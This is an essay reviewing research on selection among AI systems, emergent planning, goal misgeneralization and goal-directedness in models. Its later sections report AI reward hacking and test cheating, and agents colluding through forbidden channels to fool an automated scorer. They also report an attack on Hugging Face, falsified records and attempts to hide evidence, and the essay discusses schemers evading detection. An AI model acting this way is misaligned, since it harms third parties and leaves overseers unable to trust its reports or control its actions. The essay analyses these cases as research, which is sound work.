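Later methods apply selection to text and code. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) mentions PromptBreeder and EvoPrompt, which evolve prompts that improve a language model's performance on a task, and AutoDAN, which evolves prompts that get around a model's safeguards. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (Boudry, 2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents. The system picks an agent, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the result on programming problems. Because the agents modify their own code, agents that program better can also produce better variants. But people chose the tests that largely determine which agents have offspring.

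### Why a league keeps old opponents

In self-play, a program learns a game by playing against itself, so every change to the program also changes its opponent. A program that learns rock-paper-scissors only from its latest version can cycle from Rock to Paper to Scissors and back to Rock, like the earlier players who replied to last period's population. Once back at Rock, it would lose to the Paper it played two versions earlier.

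DeepMind's AlphaStar, a program for the strategy game StarCraft II, trained in a league designed to prevent such loops. The league kept frozen copies of earlier players, and current players had to keep playing against them, especially the ones they often lost to. The league also trained "exploiters" to find weaknesses in other players.

A league therefore has variation and heredity but relatively little selection, because losing players stay in it. This protects it from a problem of small natural populations. In the finite version of Dekel and Scotchmer's game, C can die out, leaving nothing to displace B, whereas a league would still have a copy of C.

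The number of old opponents a league needs depends on the game. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) represented a game as a shape, with height showing playing strength and width showing the number of cycles among strategies of that strength. They proved that a wide class of games is shaped like a spinning top, and found the same shape in data from nine real games.

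Suppose that strategies A, B and C are at the same level of strength, and that B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, while a stronger strategy, D, beats all three. A player who trains only against A may learn B and stop improving, but a player who has to beat A, B and C must learn D. Training therefore needs a larger population of opponents to make reliable progress at levels of strength where many strategies beat one another in cycles like this.

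There are few cycles near the tip, because players who make almost no mistakes have few ways to beat one another. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw. *JiangJun* (2023) analysed over 10,000 games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, from an online platform and found that cycles were strongest among players of middling skill and weaker among both better and worse players.

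### Superhuman Go programs with a weakness

A program that can beat the best humans can still lose to an opponent unlike any it faced in training. KataGo learned Go mostly by playing itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs specifically to defeat it. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, by luring it into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well.

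The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, so the weakness was not limited to one training run. Human experts could also learn the attack and use it to beat such programs consistently. Wang and colleagues then tested versions of KataGo trained to defend against the attack and found that the core weakness remained.

Self-play improved KataGo against opponents similar to itself. A policy can play almost optimally against that population and very badly against an opponent outside it. Adding exploiters to training widens the range of opponents, but it can reveal only the weaknesses that the exploiters find.

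### Families of published models

Hugging Face is a website where developers publish AI models. Other developers can train a model further on their own data, which is called fine-tuning, and publish the result. The original model and the fine-tuned one can therefore be treated as parent and child. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models on the site.

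One family in the data begins with a language model from IBM, which has 146 descendants. The family spans five generations, but only two of the original model's 18 children have children of their own.

Laufer and colleagues measured inheritance by comparing the labels attached to each model, such as its licence, languages and task. Models from the same family had more similar labels than random pairs, as we would expect from heredity. But models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent.

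Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern. Suppose a parent has 100 yes-or-no traits, and each child flips every trait with 10% probability. A child then shares 90 traits with its parent on average, but only 82 with a sibling. Now suppose all children change the same ten traits, and each also changes three others at random. A child shares 87 traits with its parent and at least 94 with a sibling. Siblings can be more alike than parent and child only if their changes tend to go in the same direction.

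Laufer and colleagues found that traits tended to change in particular directions from parent models to their children. Licences changed in 15% of about 320,000 parent–child pairs, and 84% of those changes fitted a single ordering, broadly from restrictive or commercial licences to more permissive ones. Some of the changes may have broken the terms of the original licence. The listed task changed in 23% of cases. Children also supported fewer languages, though usually still English, and their documentation was about half as long as their parents'.

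These are changes in descriptions, which may be weak evidence of how a model behaves. A fine-tuned model inherits its parent's parameters, but the study did not compare them. About 30% of derivative models had documentation containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", so some siblings may look alike because the same software wrote their documentation.

A steady trend can also arise without selection. Suppose every model has two children, 15% of the children of models with restrictive licences switch to permissive ones, and none switch back. Among the fifth-generation descendants of a model with a restrictive licence, 56% would have permissive licences, although no model had more children than any other. To test for selection, we would have to check whether models with permissive licences are fine-tuned more often.

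### Selection among language-model agents

Pilgrim and colleagues separated the effects of selection from those of biased mutation by including a population without selection. Each population had 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent did a calculation with five-digit numbers.

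Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. The other ignored mistakes but charged 1 unit for every token, or small piece of text, the agent wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using the model's rewrite of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. In the populations without selection, two random agents left each round and random survivors supplied the new prompts.

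The table gives averages over ten runs. The profits follow from the payment rules.

| Population | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer | Average profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| fines for mistakes | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | −215 to +70 |
| charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | −209 to −60 |
| no selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | none |

No agent knew the payment rules, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds, so none could have been trying to make money. The populations still adapted to their markets, much as Alchian's population of firms does even when no individual firm adjusts. Selection acted on prompts, while the model's parameters stayed the same.

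Accuracy collapsed in the token market, even though the market never penalized it. Agents that wrote out their working used more tokens and got more answers right, with a correlation of 0.82 between token use and accuracy. Prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" saved money by stopping agents from writing out their working. In eight of the ten runs, the whole final population descended from a single founder.

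The populations without selection also became more accurate. The change was not statistically significant, but it suggests that the model may tend to make prompts more careful when it rewrites them. Selection probably explains only part of the rise from 37% to 94%. Selection also did not produce the most profitable behaviour in the token market, where the average agent was still losing money in the last round.

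Pilgrim and colleagues also describe Vallinder and Hughes's (2024) experiment on cooperation, in which agents repeatedly chose whether to give resources to others. After each of ten generations, the most successful half survived and gave advice to newcomers, who wrote their own strategies. Cooperation increased among agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased with GPT-4o, and did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5. The experiment had no comparison population without selection, so how the models tend to write new strategies may account for some of the change.

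In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), language models instructed to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral wrote complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Newcomers were more likely to adopt the kinds of strategy that had done well. Selection acted on these written rules, which researchers could check in advance, rather than on a model's choices in each round.

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) used the diner's dilemma, in which people split a restaurant bill and each is tempted to order the expensive dish. Agents could copy one another's strategies over ten rounds. In preliminary results, heavier punishment led them to cooperate, and two strategies with equal payoffs rose and fell in frequency without either taking over, as we would expect from ties in repeated games. The language model always followed its assigned strategy, so we may learn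 more about those strategies than about the model.

### Whether competition selects for selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection as companies compete for customers: AI systems differ, new ones inherit features from earlier ones, and features that help a system spread become more common. Natural selection usually produces selfish organisms, so Hendrycks expects it to favour selfish AI systems too. Animals evolve to help others mainly when those others are relatives or can return the favour, and he doubts that either condition would protect people from far more capable AI.

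*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) calls traits selfish if they expand AI systems' influence at people's expense. One example is a system that helps people build successors that are more intelligent and harder to understand. A system could expand AI influence in this way without wanting power. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes an agent's goals from dispositions such as vengefulness, which can affect how it pursues almost any goal.

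Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet many breeds are gentle and obedient because breeders chose dogs with those traits. They argue that the result depends on who controls reproduction. People decide which AI systems to build and release, and they generally want systems that obey them. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and outcompeting its rivals. But breeders can also want aggression, as with fighting dogs, so Boudry and Friederich don't claim that domesticated AI is necessarily safe.

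*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) likewise argues that selection for usefulness makes AI systems submissive. It calls flattery a more realistic danger than a desire for control, because a chatbot that agrees with everything can reinforce a user's delusions.

The comparison with breeding shows that we can't infer selfishness directly from natural selection, but people can also select for traits they never wanted. Pilgrim and colleagues' token market filled up with wrong answers because it paid as much for them as for right ones. Customers who can't check an AI system's work might also pay as much for bad work as for good. They could end up with careless or flattering systems, although this is still far from selecting for a desire for power.

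A system that understood how people choose between systems could also hide its selfish traits. Boudry and Friederich answer that only a system that already had selfish aims would have a reason to do this, so selection would not explain where those aims came from. Training might create such aims by accident, but the argument would then depend on how training works instead of on competition between systems.

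In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They think the comparison with domestic animals is too reassuring. Farmers selected for traits such as the taste of milk, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence, which allows humans to control other animals. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any human without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, so this is weak evidence about systems with a wider range of actions.

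Müller and colleagues also point out that anyone can copy and modify an openly published model, and may select for engagement or the ability to evade filters. Boudry regards this as selection by many breeders, whose different preferences make it less likely that one selfish type will take over. But the licence changes on Hugging Face suggest that a developer can't count on later developers to keep the original restrictions.

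Both sides agree that AI systems that reproduced without human control would be dangerous. Attempts to delete them would favour those hardest to delete, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry expects a lasting contest like that between computer viruses and antivirus software, but thinks current methods are not close to starting it. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty about a serious threat is no reason to delay affordable protection.

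In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but say that regulators need measurable thresholds to apply it. They propose assessing the whole system around a model, since a model that can't evolve by itself might evolve as part of software that copies, varies and selects agents.

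## What has been found in trained systems

Researchers can test some claims about planning and goals directly, because they can read the numbers inside a trained network, change them and observe how its behaviour changes. The strongest evidence of planning comes from networks that solve puzzles and play board games. Evidence about the goals of large language models is newer and comes mostly from observing their behaviour.

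### A network that learned to plan

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network trained by reward to play the game. Its designers gave it neither a model of what each move would do nor a procedure for searching through moves. They gave it time to compute by having each of its three layers run three rounds of calculation before every move.

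The network solves more levels if researchers make the player stand still for a few steps at the start. This suggests planning, but rules of thumb might also benefit from the extra computation, so Bush and colleagues examined the network's internals. They count an agent as a planner if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

They first checked whether the network stores its future moves. For each square, they used linear probes to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to each. Linear probes are simple classifiers, here based on weighted sums of the 32 numbers a layer holds for a square. Each probe has only 160 weights, far too few to solve the puzzle. The probes predicted later moves much better than similar probes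 given only the board, and the predicted directions usually joined up into paths from boxes to targets.

These paths change as the network computes. In one level, the network began with a direct route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one that would work. It extended several paths at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. When Bush and colleagues held the player still for five steps, which gave the network 15 more rounds of calculation, the probes' predictions improved, as they should if the network was refining a plan.

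### Changing the plan

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To show that a stored plan guides behaviour, researchers have to change the plan and check whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

For each possible answer, a probe has its own list of 32 weights. Adding those weights to the network's 32 numbers for a square pushes the network towards representing that answer there:

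new numbers for the square = old numbers + probe's weights for the chosen answer.

Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added "never" to squares along the short route and added the direction leading into the long route at its start. They counted the intervention as a success if the network then took the long route to solve the level. For comparison, they also added random weights of similar size, because any disturbance might divert the network from its usual route.

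| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, probe's weights | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Player's route, random weights | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Box's route, probe's weights | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Box's route, random weights | 32% | 31% | 4% |

Each figure is an average over five sets of weights, tested on 200 levels. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the paths read by the probes also switched to the long route, so the network had formed a different plan and followed it. During training, the network developed these stored paths and the ability to benefit from standing still at about the same time.

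The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but left open whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in any environment. Their results still support one step in the argument about learned optimizers, because training by reward produced something like a search procedure that nobody had designed.

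### Looking ahead in chess and verse

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a separate search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) studied the network on its own, using puzzles that are hard to solve without considering later moves. One method, activation patching, replaces some of the network's internal numbers with those from a different position and measures how much less likely the correct move becomes. Replacing the numbers for a square where a later move would land had an unusually large effect, as did blocking a single connection that carried information between squares.

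Looking ahead along one line of play does not amount to search, which compares several lines, and Jenner and colleagues did not test for it. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network processes information about alternative lines and about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

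*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles that the same network "forgets", meaning that it finds the right move in an earlier layer but then chooses another. The paper attributes this to learned preferences for certain moves, which override a look-ahead mechanism that still works on these puzzles. A network can therefore contain a planning mechanism and still act out of habit, which fits the view that training produces a mixture of the two.

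Language models can also plan ahead, at least over a line of verse. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations represented the word "rabbit", which the model then used to end the line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". This shows that the chosen rhyme influenced the words leading up to it, but not that the model has an aim lasting longer than the poem.

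### Reaching the coin or the end of the level

A network that plans well may still plan for the wrong outcome. The best-known experiments on this use CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left of each level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents that earned 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often missed the coin and ran to the end.

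The failure became less common as the researchers placed the coin at random in more of the training levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that training with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to go on to collect coins anywhere in the level. Running to the end no longer earned full reward in training, so training could distinguish between the two goals.

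Correcting a misgeneralised goal doesn't always require more reward information. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that an agent came to pursue the coin after further learning on the altered levels, where it received no rewards. But this requires access to situations in which the possible goals lead to different behavior, and developers may not know in advance which situations those are.

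Sometimes it is unclear whether the agent has made a mistake. In a maze experiment by Di Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line went to a yellow gem when given a choice between the gem and a red line. This is a failure only if the developers cared about shape instead of colour, and the training rewards were consistent with either goal.

The CoinRun experiments also don't show whether the agent had learned the goal of reaching the end of the level or only to keep moving right and jump over things. Testing it on levels that end on the left would help distinguish the two. The experiments show that skills can carry over to new situations when the intended goal does not, but what the agent learned instead may be better described as a habit than a goal.

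### How much of its ability a language model uses

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good aims as systems grow more capable, because a system with other aims may find it useful to look helpful. Poor performance is ambiguous too, since a system that fails at a task might lack the ability or might not try hard enough.

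Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate ability from effort. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it by

(actual performance − random performance) ÷ (performance with full use of abilities − random performance).

A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, even if that isn't very well, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance.

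In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement has a typical error of 10%. Two random blocks make a 15 cm tower on average, while the tallest two of five average 17.5 cm. If a model's measuring skill, tested separately, would let it average 17.3 cm, but its towers average only 16.4 cm, its goal-directedness is (16.4 − 15) ÷ (17.3 − 15), or about 0.61.

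Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Most scored below 1 on at least some tasks, even with five blocks or fewer. They often took too few measurements. Averaging 16 measurements of an 8 cm block reduces the typical error from 0.8 cm for a single measurement to 0.2 cm. Every model measured blocks fewer times when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure several times, and continued without doing so.

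Ability and goal-directedness did not always go together. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement of blocks, but did no better than the other models when they also had to work out the arrangement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest overall scores for goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score measures a lasting property of each model. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level its abilities would allow.

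Another test comes closer to measuring persistence after a setback. A model had to build a tower from 15 blocks. The tower fell once it reached a certain height, and the model could then rebuild it or give up. Except for the Gemini models, models that scored higher on the main measure also tended to rebuild more.

The measure covers only the goal in the prompt, so a model trained to keep its answers short might score badly because it is successfully pursuing brevity. Everitt and colleagues also had to leave out models that reason at length before answering, because those models kept inventing the results of their own actions. Their findings therefore apply to an earlier generation of models and are weak evidence about the agents that developers now train for long jobs.

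### Consistent and inconsistent errors

When a model fails, it may be pursuing the wrong outcome consistently or producing a different outcome each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated these possibilities by giving models the same task many times and splitting their errors:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the difference between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance.

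Suppose a model writes a program that must pass ten tests, and we score each test as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If the model passes a test with probability *p*, its error on that test is 1 − *p*, its squared bias is (1 − *p*)², and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Three models might produce these results:

| Model's behaviour over many attempts | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
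|---|---|---|---|---|
| always fails the same five tests | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| passes each test half the time | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| passes each test 99% of the time | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99% |

The last model is by far the most reliable, yet it has the highest error-incoherence, which measures only what the remaining errors are like, not how many there are.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models on science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. To check whether hard questions were causing both long reasoning and scattered answers, they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent, even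 though both groups were about equally accurate.

The effect of model size was more mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, meaning that they learned which point to move towards sooner than they learned to keep moving towards it over many steps.

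Averaging several answers reduces variance without changing bias, and averaging four cuts variance to about a quarter. An agent acting in the world usually can't do this, because it can't undo its actions and try again. Hägele and colleagues concluded that advanced systems doing complex tasks are more likely to fail inconsistently than to pursue a stable but unintended goal. They made an exception for training that rewards the wrong thing, where they worry that consistent errors would dominate as models improve.

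### Objections to the hot-mess result

The conclusion drew criticism on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that a share of error is weak evidence of whether a system pursues goals. A broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent, and a very capable model with tiny errors can count as incoherent.

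Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that he would still prefer inconsistent errors. If a model's unintended behaviour varies between copies and over time, the copies are less likely to work steadily towards the same bad outcome. He apologized for sloppy wording in the accompanying blog post, and the team revised the post. In the same discussion, another team member agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name, because it can also refer to how many errors a model makes or whether its errors within one attempt fit together.

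RobertM also argued that the paper assumes away schemers, systems that behave well in order to gain power later. Sohl-Dickstein answered that a schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted. But the measure can detect this bias only when the schemer acts on its real aim. A schemer that answered every test question correctly while waiting for an opportunity would make no errors to split into bias and variance.

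*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison between long and short attempts. A short chain of reasoning may make only one or two answers to a question look plausible, while a longer chain can do so for more. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers because of the questions themselves, so the variation wouldn't show that long reasoning makes models lose track of what they are doing.

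The link between length and inconsistent errors is therefore well supported for these models and tasks, but its cause is uncertain. The link is also weak evidence about whether future systems will have goals. The tasks had clear correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues think the rewards largely matched what developers wanted. The gap between rewards and what developers want may be larger for agents on long programming jobs.

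### Cheating on programming tasks

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reported on its attempt to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR could not get a reliable estimate.

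METR counts a model as cheating if it improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. It had a higher rate of detected cheating than any other public model METR had tested with the same software.

METR usually counts these attempts as failures, which gives an estimated time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes raises the estimate to more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gives 71 hours (interval: 13 to 11,400 hours). METR regards none of these numbers as a robust measurement.

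GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, like the CoinRun agent's runs to the end of the level, shows that a system can earn reward in ways its developers did not want. But GPT-5.6 Sol had written instructions, so it had much more information than the CoinRun agent about what its developers wanted. METR cautions that the wording of the task and prompts can also affect how often a model cheats, so the rate may not be a fixed property of the model.

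Some incidents that OpenAI shared with METR involved concealment, including attempts by one copy of the model to get another to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR nevertheless found it somewhat reassuring that this behaviour was easy to see, since more dangerous tendencies would probably have been visible too. It would worry more if a later model seemed much better behaved, because training might have taught that model to avoid detection. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report, though METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

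### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. The Decoder, in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, gave the early explanation that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test. After six days at OpenAI's offices, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents were instead mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

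In one test, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Each task required an agent to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string, but some tasks were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages. Many of them had impossible tasks and had been looking for a way to cheat.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the secret strings without using the weakness. They could have submitted these strings for full marks, but after reading a paper about the test, they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. Hundreds of them then spent days on shared projects to make cheating look legitimate, and this work led to the attack on Hugging Face.

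About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been using the message channel for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined. In their written reasoning, they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". At least one agent refused after judging the activity malicious.

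Agents also falsified parts of their own records in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, though the cases the investigators noticed were small tests. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) adds that agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. Their deception targeted the automated scorer.

Most of the activity came from a model that the investigators call the "highly-persistent internal model". According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), it was a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The investigators could not run new experiments on the prototype. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and these agents often made mistakes. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, and OpenAI and the investigators agreed on its questions. Those questions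 did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents under investigation would have done worse things in other circumstances.

### A stable goal or persistence on a task

While running, the agents fitted the ordinary meaning of "goal-directed" very well. They kept working towards a passing score and changed methods when one failed. The models that Everitt and colleagues had tested a year earlier were less persistent, and often measured a block only once.

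The agents also acted on their beliefs about the scorer rather than on the rewards available. They held back a correct string because they expected the scorer to reject it, and spent days trying to solve a problem that did not exist. An agent that had only learned to submit whatever scored well would have had no reason to withhold it. This behaviour is hard to explain unless the agents had some internal representation of the scorer and tended to choose actions they expected it to accept.

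It is less clear that they had a goal beyond the assigned task. Breaking into Hugging Face seems to have been a means to an end. One of the main coordinators appeared to lose interest when it found no connection between Hugging Face's systems and its own task, although its transcript ended soon afterwards. A system pursuing access or power for its own sake would have had more reason to continue.

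These agents tried to appear successful, as one would expect if training had rewarded high scores more reliably than honest reports of failure. Persistence on the assigned task doesn't fully explain this behavior either, because an agent that cared about doing the task as its developers intended could have reported that it was impossible.

Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others. This doesn't fit an agent that cares only about its own score, unless it has nothing to lose. Some agents believed they had nothing to lose because they had already seen a secret string and expected the scorer to disqualify them, and other agents used this as an argument when recruiting volunteers. But agents also left behind tools that would send information to the group after their own runs had ended, when they could no longer earn reward themselves. A tendency to help similar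 agents, perhaps learned from text about people working in teams, could explain this without a long-term plan.

Habit may also explain part of the cooperation. Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. If some agents earned more reward by sharing answers, training would have made later agents more likely to look for messages and join in. An agent could then have combined a learned habit of cooperating with new plans for a particular test.

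The high rate of participation is not directly comparable with the "hot mess" finding, although it looks like the opposite. Hägele and colleagues compared separate attempts by models that could not communicate, whereas these agents read one another's messages and gave one another assignments. The 90% figure also covers only agents that had already found and used a forbidden channel, not all of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched.

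Researchers could distinguish a stable goal from persistence on one task by giving the same model unrelated tasks with different scorers and checking whether it sought the same outcome in all of them. They could also truthfully tell an agent that it had passed, then see whether it stopped. METR has called for companies to investigate the motives behind serious incidents and how training produced them, ideally with independent researchers. Such work would require access to the model and its training history, which the Hugging Face investigators did not have.
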